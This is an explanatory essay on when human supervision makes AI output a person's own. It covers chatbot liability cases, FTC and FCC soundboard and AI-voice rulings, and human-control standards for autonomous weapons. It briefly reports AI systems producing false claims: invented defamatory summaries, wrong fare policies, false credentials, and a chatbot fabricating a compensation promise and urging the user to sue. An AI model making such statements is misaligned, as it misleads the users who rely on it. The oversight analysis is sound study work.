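# When Human Supervision Makes an AI System's Output the Human's Own

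## What it means for an AI system's output to be a person's own

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person supervise them. A caseworker confirms a recommendation, an editor reads a machine's draft before it goes out, or a driver watches the road while the car steers itself. These people are there to catch errors, and often also to make the result count as something a human said or did. This is usually called attribution, which means treating an output as a particular person's speech, decision or act for the purpose of some rule or moral judgement.

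One such supervisor works in a call centre with a soundboard, software that lets her talk to people by playing recorded clips. Other people wrote and recorded the clips, but she listens to the caller and chooses which one to play next, and when. According to an account on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, some clips are short responses such as "I understand," "exactly" and "yeah," and she can play another to assure the caller that the agent is a real person using audio clips. Another supervisor is an army officer who works with a computer system that analyses surveillance data and proposes targets. He did not gather the data or draw up the list, but he approves or rejects each target, and no strike goes ahead without his approval.

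The soundboard may contain no AI, and the targeting system may be very complex, but both raise the question of whether the output, a sentence or a strike, is the supervisor's own. Each supervisor makes a choice without which the output would not occur, but leaves most of the content to something or someone else.

### Four meanings of "the human's own"

People who answer yes may have any of four things in mind.

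People who call an AI system's output a person's own may be classifying it under a rule. Some rules apply only to human speech or only to human decisions, so somebody has to decide whether the operator's recorded sentence counts as her talking (the American telemarketing regulator has changed its position on this). They may instead mean authorship, which is shaping the content of an output rather than permitting it. The officer can have full power to stop a strike without having shaped it. They may mean liability, a legal duty to answer for harm, which can fall on someone who neither made nor supervised the output. Or they may mean that the supervisor deserves the blame if the strike kills the wrong people, and the credit if a refusal saves them.

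In ordinary life one person usually fits all four descriptions, so a single phrase is enough. Someone who writes a libellous letter to a newspaper has spoken, is the author, may have to pay damages and deserves the blame. When a machine produces the output, a person can fit some of these descriptions and not others, as in a German judgment of May 2026.

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered two of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam". Each summary opened with "yes" and connected the publisher with companies it had no ties to. None of the web pages linked in the summaries made that connection. The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an interim injunction and mostly won.

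The judges classified the summaries as Google's own statements because the texts had their own wording and structure, they contained claims found in no source, and only Google had influence over the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls this "authorship rather than retrieval". But no person at Google had composed the sentences. When the judges weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, they gave Google's side less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. Google lost on liability and now risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. The German claim for an injunction does not depend on fault, although the judges remarked that Google had failed to check the summaries against their sources even after the publishers complained. Google has said that it will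 appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

Attribution is much easier in the Munich case because the defendant was a company, and a company can have statements of its own that no individual in it made. Calling an output the operator's or the officer's own, however, is a claim about what a particular human being did.

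### In the loop, on the loop and in name only

Engineers and military planners distinguish between supervision with a human in the loop and supervision with a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it, for instance by approving or selecting it. The operator and the officer are both in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The call centre operator would be on the loop if software chose the clips and the operator only listened, ready to cut in. The crew of an air-defence battery are on the loop when the battery fires at incoming missiles by itself and they can halt it with a switch.

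In practice, supervising in the loop differs from supervising on the loop when the supervisor does nothing. If an officer falls asleep, the strikes on his list are held up when he is in the loop but continue when he is on it.

Neither phrase settles how much the person affects the output. Supervision is nominal, or rubber-stamping, when it exists in form but has little or no effect on what the system does. An officer can be in the loop and approve every target without looking at it. An observer can't detect this from his approval rate alone. If he accepts 98 proposals out of 100, he may be approving nearly everything without looking, or the system may have made 98 sound proposals and two bad ones, which he caught. An observer can tell the difference only by seeing how he treats bad proposals.

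Supervision can become nominal through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Even conscientious people can develop this bias, because a system that is usually right gives them good reason to trust it and little practice in finding its mistakes. People other than professional supervisors also show this kind of trust. In a 2026 case about a medical practice's chatbot, judges in the German city of Hamm observed that many consumers place special faith in computer-generated answers because they think machines are less prone to error than people.

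A supervisor free of any such bias may still be a rubber stamp, if the job leaves her no room to be anything else.

### What a supervisor needs

The most obvious requirement is that a supervisor has enough time to notice, judge and change an output before it takes effect. The soundboard operator has perhaps a second or two after the caller stops talking before the silence begins to sound odd. She can cut off a clip once it is playing, but the caller will already have heard the first words. The officer may have days for a building and a few seconds for a moving vehicle.

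Time is of little use without veto power, the practical ability and authority to stop or reverse an output. A person can have the ability without the authority, or the authority without much practical ability. A call-centre worker can physically hang up, but she may lose her job for it. An officer may have a formal right to refuse any target, but if he must justify each refusal to a superior while approvals need no explanation, his veto is weaker in practice than on paper. It also matters whether the person can reverse an output or only stop it. An officer can't reverse a strike once it has happened, while an agency can withdraw a wrong letter about a benefit, though with some harm to the person who received it.

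Authorship is a different kind of criterion, because a person can have ample time to review an output and an absolute veto over it without being its author. A newspaper censor reads every article before publication and can block any of them, but nobody calls him the author of the newspaper. Authorship also comes in degrees. The soundboard operator chooses and orders sentences that others wrote, which makes him more of an author than the censor but less of one than an editor who rewrites a paragraph.

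It is less clear how much a person must shape a text for it to count as theirs. A president who delivers a speechwriter's text makes the speech hers, even if she wrote none of it. German courts call this kind of adoption *Zu-Eigen-Machen*, "making one's own". For website material, they ask whether a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would see that the operator had taken responsibility for it. LG München I repeats a warning from Germany's highest civil court that judges should be cautious about finding this when the content is someone else's. Because the test concerns outward appearance, someone can meet it without having shaped the content, so authorship and adoption are separate ways for words to become a person's own.

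Whether time, veto and authorship matter in practice depends on two further conditions. The first is how much the supervisor can see of the output, its grounds and its likely effects. An officer who sees a name and a score can refuse, but he has no basis for disagreeing with the system unless he also sees the intercepted messages behind the score.

The other is workload. An officer with 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift has an average of two minutes for each, even if none of the targets is urgent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates telemarketing in the United States, found the same problem with soundboards. Consumers complained that they were not getting appropriate responses, even when they asked for a live agent, and the agency learned that operators were often handling several calls at once. An operator in that position can still play or silence any clip, but she can't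 listen to every caller.

### Liability with no supervisor at all

In much of the law, an organisation is liable for harm whether or not anybody supervised the system that caused it. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even when no manager did anything wrong, so a company whose operator plays a false clip can expect to pay for the harm. Under agency law, someone who acts for a firm within the authority it has given them can bind the firm, as a sales agent does by agreeing a price. In negligence, an organisation is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

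The usual rules of employment and agency require a person who acted for the organisation. An AI system has no legal personality in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, began its analysis of AI harms from that premise, as HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains. When no human took part, a claimant will therefore usually do better to rely on negligence or another rule about the organisation's own conduct.

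The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The claimant, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

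Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. He also found every element of negligent misrepresentation, which are a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest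 and fees.

Air Canada was held liable even though both sides accepted that no employee had taken part in the chat, so its liability did not depend on having a person monitor the chat. A human monitor might have caught the error or helped the airline show that it took reasonable care.

*Moffatt* is a modest authority because, as Business Law Today concedes, it is not a court decision. Courts have since reached similar results. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic-medicine practice whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The judges rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. They accepted that no human decision lay behind any single answer, but held the practice responsible because it had chosen to run the chatbot and had set its limits. After a complaint, the practice had stopped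 the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as proof of how much influence it had. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the ruling consistent with *Moffatt*. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), since the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

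The law elsewhere is moving in a similar direction, but is less settled. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK taskforce, in its final statement published in 2026, expects existing contract and tort law to govern most AI harms. In the United States, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over AI-generated statements. The decision lets the case proceed but does not make Google liable.

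Supervision therefore matters most where a rule depends on whether a person spoke, decided or created something. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China applied such a rule in January 2026. A user surnamed Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and its answers described a campus that does not exist. When Liang produced evidence, the system generated a promise of compensation if its content proved wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system cannot independently make a legally binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised this one to express intent on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed, and that Chinese courts now require a provider to pay for false output only if it was at fault.

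Liang would have had a much stronger claim on the promise if an employee with the authority to make it had read the sentence and pressed "send". It is harder to say what should follow if the employee had pressed "send" without reading the sentence, or had only been able to stop the message. Judges and regulators have faced versions of that question for years, and some of the earliest concerned telephone calls.

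## Rulings on telephone calls: soundboards and AI voices

American law treats prerecorded sales calls more strictly than live ones. A company may have an employee call strangers with a sales pitch if it respects the do-not-call list and some other rules, but it usually needs a person's written agreement before playing them a recording. In a soundboard call, a live person chooses which recordings the consumer hears. Regulators have sometimes classed these calls as live and sometimes as prerecorded.

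### How a soundboard call works

In 2009 Call Assistant, a telemarketing company, described its system to the FTC, whose staff summarised the description in their letter of 11 September. An agent placed a call, heard the consumer's greeting, and either answered in her own voice or pressed a button to play a recorded clip from the script. She then listened to the reply and made the same choice again. She could interrupt a clip at any moment. According to the company, one agent stayed on each call throughout and heard every word.

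On that description the agent is in the loop and has a veto over every clip.

Other call centres gave their agents less to do. Yodel Technologies, which found sales leads for other firms, used a predictive dialler, software that rings numbers automatically. Manatt's *Oklahoma Federal Court Sides With Plaintiff's Vicarious Liability TCPA Claim* explains that the dialler detected when a potential customer had picked up and then transferred the call to a soundboard agent. Yodel's agents had no say in whom the company rang.

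The Soundboard Association, the industry's trade body, has argued that recordings cut costs and give information and disclaimers accurately. It adds that the software creates jobs for people whose accent or disability would make them hard for customers to understand. Judge Wilkins lists these advantages in his majority opinion in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

### The consent rule and the exemption of 2009

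Congress told the FTC in 1994 to write rules against deceptive and abusive telemarketing, and the agency adopted the Telemarketing Sales Rule the following year. In 2008 it amended the rule to forbid "initiating any outbound telephone call that delivers a prerecorded message" unless the person called has agreed in writing. The agreement must show that the person is willing to receive recorded calls from that seller and include their telephone number and signature. The FTC began requiring these agreements on 1 September 2009. Charities can still play recordings to their members and past donors without a written agreement.

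In *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the rule makes robocalls prohibitively expensive for sales. A decision that a firm's calls count as recorded is therefore close to a ban if the firm calls strangers.

The FTC justified the amendment on privacy grounds. It thought that a ringing telephone could already be disruptive, and that the intrusion was far worse "when there is no human being on the other end of the line". It also foresaw interactive recordings that a listener could hardly tell from a person. It did not exempt these in advance, but it let companies ask for an exemption once the technology existed.

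Call Assistant asked whether the new rule applied to its calls. Lois Greisman, an associate director in the FTC's marketing practices division, replied that it did not. She wrote that the calls the rule prohibited had no live agent who "controls the content and continuity of what is said" in answer to the consumer. Call Assistant's agents had that control because they listened continuously and chose each response.

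Control in Greisman's sense requires very little authorship, since an agent could exercise it just by selecting clips. But she could also speak in her own words, so she was never limited to the clips on her screen.

Greisman wrote that her opinion applied only as far as the company's practice matched its description, and that it expressed the views of the staff, which did not bind the Commission.

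### What the staff learned about the operators

After the FTC sent the 2009 letter, it received complaints about unsuitable replies and missing live agents. Some consumers also reported that the call ended when they asked a question. FTC staff gathered evidence that some companies routinely had one agent handle several calls at once, and firms that did this were citing the letter as a defence when consumers sued them.

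The industry's own statements are better evidence of how common a practice is than complaints are, since people who are content with a call rarely write to a regulator. According to Judge Wilkins, a telemarketing trade group's representatives acknowledged at a meeting in February 2016 that one agent frequently handled several calls at once. A trade group representative also told FTC staff that no call centre would use soundboards if each agent could handle only one call at a time, because the software paid for itself only by increasing the number of calls per agent. The Soundboard Association objected that the practices in the complaints broke the trade's code of conduct, and that the FTC should punish the offenders rather than the whole industry.

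Handling several calls undermines the control that Greisman had relied on, because an agent can't choose a fitting reply to something she hasn't heard.

### The reversal of November 2016

On 10 November 2016 Greisman wrote to Call Assistant again. She revoked her first letter, effective 12 May 2017, and gave two reasons.

One reason was the abuses. The 2009 letter had assumed that a clip substituted for the agent's own voice, but agents were using clips to hold several conversations at once, which nobody can do in their own voice. The other reason was the wording of the rule. Soundboard calls "deliver a prerecorded message" because the consumer hears a recording.

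The FTC staff wrote that limiting each agent to one call at a time would not change their analysis, according to Kelley Drye's *Judge Upholds FTC Staff Opinion that Avatar Calls are Prerecorded Messages* ("avatar" is another name for a soundboard). If the abuses had been the only problem, the FTC could have kept the exemption for agents who work under that limit. But the argument from wording rules out that exemption, because a clip is recorded even when the agent is handling only one call.

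The staff also described a call between one agent and one consumer. The agent plays a recorded offer and, once the consumer says "yes" or presses 1, transfers the call to a seller. They saw no difference between this and an ordinary robocall made to find sales leads. The agent's supervision here is nominal, because a machine could recognise a "yes" just as well. The comparison is less persuasive for an agent who spends ten minutes answering a consumer's questions with recorded clips.

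A weakness of the appeal to plain wording is that the wording had not changed since 2009, when the same official read it the other way. The abuses led the staff to return to the question, and the wording explains why their new answer went so far. Judge Wilkins later remarked that the 2009 letter may never have allowed an agent to handle several calls, because Call Assistant had not mentioned the practice. If he is right, the two letters conflict only over agents who handle one call at a time.

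Companies could still use soundboards to answer calls that consumers had made, and for calls that sold nothing, such as surveys and political calls.

### *Soundboard Association v. FTC*

The Soundboard Association sued in January 2017, arguing that the FTC should have consulted the public before changing its position. It also argued that the exemption for charities' past donors made the rule discriminate between messages by their content, in violation of the First Amendment. It did not ask the court to strike down the staff's reading of the rule as unreasonable.

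Judge Mehta rejected both arguments on 24 April 2017. He held that an agency need not consult anyone before announcing how it reads an existing rule, and that the charity exemption depends on whom the caller rings, not on what the caller says. He thought soundboard calls differ markedly from traditional robocalls because there is a human being at the other end "who is sometimes revealed to the consumer and sometimes not". But nobody had asked him to decide whether that difference took the calls outside the rule, and he noted that he was not reviewing the letter's substance.

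On 27 April 2018, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out his judgment and dismissed the case. Courts can review only an agency's final action, and Judge Wilkins held for the majority that a staff opinion was not final when the commissioners were free to disagree with it. The association could still ask the Commission itself for an opinion. Judge Millett dissented, as she thought that the staff had acted as the Commission's delegates and that companies could not appeal the staff's opinion within the agency.

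The majority therefore did not decide what "delivers a prerecorded message" means or whether the rule violates free speech. On 15 April 2019, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mauro and Coyle, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*, 2019). Even if it had heard the case, it would probably not have ruled on the operator's status, because the only question in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) was whether a court can review a letter of this kind.

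### *Braver v. NorthStar* and the FCC

Judges did address the question under another law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers. The TCPA generally prohibits calls to a home line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" without the consent of the person called, and it has a similar rule for mobile phones. Consumers can sue for at least $500 per violation.

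In *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC*, Robert Braver sued on behalf of himself and a class of other consumers over calls that Yodel had made for NorthStar, a home security company. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma ruled in July 2019 that the TCPA applied to Yodel's soundboard calls, although they were not "traditional unattended prerecorded messages" (quoted in Orrick, 2021).

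Yodel then asked the judge, Stephen Friot, to break up the class or reconsider his ruling, objecting that it treated every soundboard call as prohibited, whatever the agent did. Friot refused on 5 November 2019, correcting only one sentence in a footnote, according to Justia's *Braver et al v. Northstar Alarm Services LLC et al* (2019). The objection threatened the class action because one agent may listen closely while another plays clips to three people at once. If the agent's conduct mattered, a court might have to examine the calls one by one, which would make a class action hard to sustain. In June 2021 the court approved a $1.75 million settlement. Yodel was bankrupt by then.

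Both companies had meanwhile petitioned the FCC. NorthStar asked for a ruling that soundboard calls do not use a prerecorded voice under the TCPA. Yodel asked the agency to waive its rules for soundboard calls made before 12 May 2017, when the FTC staff's new position took effect. The agency's consumer bureau denied both petitions in a ruling dated 18 December 2020 (FCC, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*).

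The bureau based its ruling on the voice that starts the call. If that voice is artificial or recorded, the caller needs consent "even if a live agent controls the initial artificial or prerecorded voice message", according to *FCC Declaratory Ruling Reaffirms Consent Standards for Soundboard Technology*. Greisman had exempted soundboards in 2009 because the agent was in control, but the bureau required consent even assuming this was true.

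A federal court in Ohio took a similar view in *Hall v. Schwartz* in September 2024. The defendant had opened a call with a recorded greeting, and a live agent was to join afterward. The National Law Review's *CRUMBLING* reports that the court readily found that the greeting was a prerecorded voice.

The FCC does give weight to human involvement when it applies the TCPA's separate restrictions on calls and texts from automatic diallers. The FCC's *In the Matter of P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020) held that a platform is not an automatic dialler if it can't send anything "without a person actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one". An employee who presses a button for every number can therefore take a text message outside those restrictions, but a recorded voice still counts as recorded when an employee presses a button for every clip.

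### AI voices

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, about 10,000 residents received calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. The calls were designed to keep Democrats from voting, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

The following month the FCC (2024) confirmed that the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes "current AI technologies that generate human voices". Callers who use such a voice need prior consent even if a live agent is on the call, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies.

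The FCC would therefore require consent even when a human operator picks or types each reply and software speaks it in a cloned voice, because the voice is artificial. The operator does at least as much as a soundboard operator, and if she types the replies, she writes every sentence herself. The FTC's rule is harder to apply to her calls, since it mentions only a "prerecorded message" and nobody recorded these sentences in advance.

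Accent-conversion software is a harder case. The agent composes and speaks every word live, and the program changes how she sounds. A court could find that the software generates a human voice, in which case the company would need the consumer's consent, or that it only alters the agent's voice, much as a telephone line does. The second reading seems better because the consumer is talking to one attentive person who answers in her own words, but the FCC's wording does not clearly rule out the first.

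### How far courts must follow the FCC

The FCC's rulings carry less weight in court than they did when the agency issued them. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted fax advertising, the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that a district court hearing a private TCPA suit is not bound by the FCC's reading of the statute. The court must interpret the statute independently, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. When a consumer sues a company over soundboard calls or AI voices, either side can now argue that the FCC was wrong.

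The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since read the statute in a way that could help soundboard users. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, reproduced by FindLaw, Jacob Howard had received a campaign text message with an attached video that would play only if he tapped it. The majority held that the TCPA prohibits making or initiating a call with a recorded voice, so it covers only recordings that begin the call. Under this reading, the majority explained, a call is lawful if a live caller first asks whether the person is willing to hear a recording. A broader reading, they added, would make it unlawful to play recorded messages to someone on hold. One judge dissented. Greenspoon Marder's *You Had Me at Hello, Not at Playback* describes the decision as apparently the first by a federal appeals court to draw this line so clearly.

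Under the *Howard* reading, whether a soundboard call needs consent would depend on how it opens. An operator who starts with a recorded "Hi, how are you today?" would need consent, but she might not if she said those words herself and then played clips for the next five minutes. However, the judges were not considering soundboards, and in their example the consumer agrees to hear the recording, which soundboard operators do not usually ask for. A later court could limit the decision on that ground.

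*Howard* and the FCC's soundboard ruling are also more similar than they look, since the bureau too wrote about calls "initiated" with a recorded voice. The FTC's rule instead prohibits initiating a call "that delivers a prerecorded message", which most naturally covers a recording played at any point in the call. A sales call that opens with a live greeting and then plays a recording might therefore comply with the TCPA in the western states but still, on the FTC staff's reading, breach the FTC's rule.

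### Does it matter that the operator chooses?

The industry based its case on the operator's choices. According to the National Law Review, Yodel told the FCC that its clips were "specifically selected and presented by a human operator in real-time", and that the agency's 1992 order implied that only an entirely recorded call counts as a recorded message. NorthStar called the soundboard an advanced version of the ordinary two-way call. The National Law Review also reports that the Soundboard Association argued that Congress had meant to stop advertisements that were broadcast over the telephone like a radio programme and gave consumers no way to respond.

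A live agent who must read a script word for word doesn't need the consumer's written consent, although she is no more the author of her sentences than a soundboard operator is. An operator who can choose from 200 clips and break in with her own voice may well have more freedom than the agent does. So a lack of authorship can't be what makes soundboard calls worse than live ones.

A live voice does guarantee attention, though, because a person can't speak to two consumers at once. Recordings remove that guarantee, and the industry had a strong financial reason to have operators handle several calls at the same time. If, as the trade representative remarked in 2016, no call centre would buy the software for one call at a time, an exemption for attentive operators would cover very few real calls. It would also be hard to enforce, since a consumer can't tell how many other calls the operator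 is handling.

In comments that Consumer Reports and several other organisations joined, the National Consumer Law Center argued from the text of the TCPA that human interaction has no bearing on whether the statute applies. The statute mentions an artificial or prerecorded voice and makes no exception for a voice that a person controls. The center made a similar argument in its *Yodel Petition Comments* and also pointed out that the court in *Braver* had already required consent for these calls.

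This is the stronger argument about what the statute means, but it proves less than it seems to. The text also doesn't mention recorded hold messages, and few people think Congress wanted to ban those. Judges need some idea of the statute's purpose to decide which recordings it covers. Congress said the purpose was to protect people from the nuisance and invasion of privacy of recorded calls. An attentive operator removes some of that harm, because the consumer can ask a question and get an answer. The call still interrupts the consumer, but a live call would too.

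Consumer advocates have themselves treated human direction as relevant. EPIC, a privacy group that had also joined the comments on NorthStar's petition, later filed comments with the FCC on AI calls. It saw no need for special consent or a disclosure when AI produces the voice in automated calls that help confirm a person's identity when they sign in to a website, partly because the words are "specifically directed by the human administrator", as in a recording. This is compatible with its position on NorthStar, because EPIC was opposing extra requirements for AI, not asking for an exemption from existing ones. But a person's control over the words evidently matters when the danger is deception.

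On balance, the regulators' rule is defensible as a precaution. It requires consent even for some calls in which the operator is attentive, but nobody has to measure her attention. That trade-off suits a rule about unwanted calls, where a mistake means a lost sale, better than it would a rule about the use of weapons.

### Consent and liability

The classification determines whether a company needs the consumer's consent before it calls. A company that has consent can use a recording or an AI voice with no operator. Both agencies take the view that an attentive operator does not make a recorded sales call lawful if the consumer hasn't consented.

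Other duties apply whether or not a call is exempt. When Greisman exempted Call Assistant in 2009, she added that its calls were still telemarketing, so an agent had to be on the line within two seconds of the consumer's greeting and had to disclose the seller's identity and the purpose of the call. A false statement about the price would have been as deceptive in a recorded clip as in the agent's own voice.

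The classification also does not settle who is liable when a call breaks the law. In *Braver*, as Manatt reports, the court held NorthStar liable for calls that Yodel made for it, although the agents who played the clips worked for Yodel. The League of Women Voters sued the political consultant Steve Kramer and three companies, including a telecoms provider, over the imitation of Biden.

Under a separate FCC test, the person who made a call is whoever physically placed it, or was so involved in placing it that the law should treat him as having done so. The FCC applied this test in *In the Matter of John M. Burkman* (2023), a case about recorded messages warning voters that the police and debt collectors would use their details if they voted by post. Calling providers had dialled the numbers for two political activists, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl. The FCC fined the activists, although they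 had neither dialled the numbers nor spoken to any of the voters.

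## Rules on weapons: human judgement and control over force

The debate over autonomous weapons is mainly about a person's choices, whereas the operator's choices made little difference to American regulators, who classified soundboard calls by what the consumer hears. Governments broadly agree that a human must answer for the use of force. They disagree about how much that person must understand and decide, and about whether the person must be able to stop a weapon that is already looking for targets by itself.

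All of them start from international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. An attacker must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions to reduce harm to civilians. These duties fall on people and states, not on machines.

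### Two standards

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has selected is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for radar sets and attacks the ones it finds is autonomous.

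The directive requires the department's developers to test weapons realistically. They must also build each weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or request new instructions. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war. Senior department officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

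None of this requires a person in the loop. American officials told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that human judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

The department has not fixed how much judgement is appropriate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the amount varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A defence against drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city (a drone that circles until it finds a target). That analysis, from May 2026, treats the 2023 version as current policy. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons"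 means.

Article 36, a British disarmament group, proposed the rival standard of "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted states to require it over each individual attack. The group reasoned that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding why, doesn't supply that control. So the proposal ruled out nominal supervision from the start. In later papers the group asked for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and an accountable person.

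"Appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement is needed, which in some cases could be very little. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, but the word alone doesn't define what it is.

Judgement and control are also different. 한겨레21's *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, reports that Pakistan's delegation distinguished the two at the UN talks in September 2025. Judgement means answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. An officer can judge well before an attack and still have no way to stop or redirect it after a change of mind.

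### The December 2025 draft, measure by measure

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 the members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This allowed the group to work on the wording without first agreeing whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

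The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. Its strictest measure on human control prohibits the use of any such weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. For example, a drone might circle a town for ten hours and attack any vehicle resembling a missile launcher. If its commander has no idea which vehicles will have entered the area by the ninth hour, the rule would bar him from using the drone there, although it might allow him to use it over open sea.

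The draft then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways states "should" ensure it. A responsible chain of command must operate the weapon, and a human must assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the weapon identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

States should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects. These limits let a commander exercise his judgement in advance, even though he doesn't see each target. If the weapon can attack only air-defence radars, within five kilometres, for 30 minutes and at most three times, he can form a fair idea of the worst that might happen. A weapon that mistakes one kind of lorry for a radar will probably repeat the mistake, and only the cap on engagements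 limits how many times.

Another measure prevents the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Without it, the other limits might hold only at launch. People could dispute which changes count as significant. Flying around a storm hardly changes a drone's mission, but extending its search by two kilometres may take it outside the area its commander checked for civilians.

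Under the measure on deactivation, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A weapon that nobody can recall would therefore comply if it switched itself off after an hour, even though the commander could veto its use only before launch.

The last measure in the list limits the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Elsewhere in the draft, states are to reduce automation bias, provide interfaces that operators can understand, and train the people who use them.

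Most of these measures take effect before the weapon finds anything to attack, so the supervisor intervenes mainly during the hours or days of planning rather than in the seconds before a strike. He is more likely to think clearly then, but he knows less about who will be in the area.

### What changed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, in den Bosch presented it at a preparatory meeting, where Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records the remark.

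One of the most disputed changes was in the human-control paragraph, where "human judgement and control" in the earlier drafts became "control and human judgement". The adopted paragraph calls for both to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict. According to in den Bosch, the report also specifies how to exercise them and lists relevant measures.

In the new word order, "human" need not describe the control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegates debated this during the final week. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase encouraged people to expect continuous human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that make an attack lawful. (A software boundary that a drone can't cross would be another kind of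 control.) Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Greece accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh was less reassured because the draft also allowed people to exercise control "indirectly", which could make their involvement remote or procedural.

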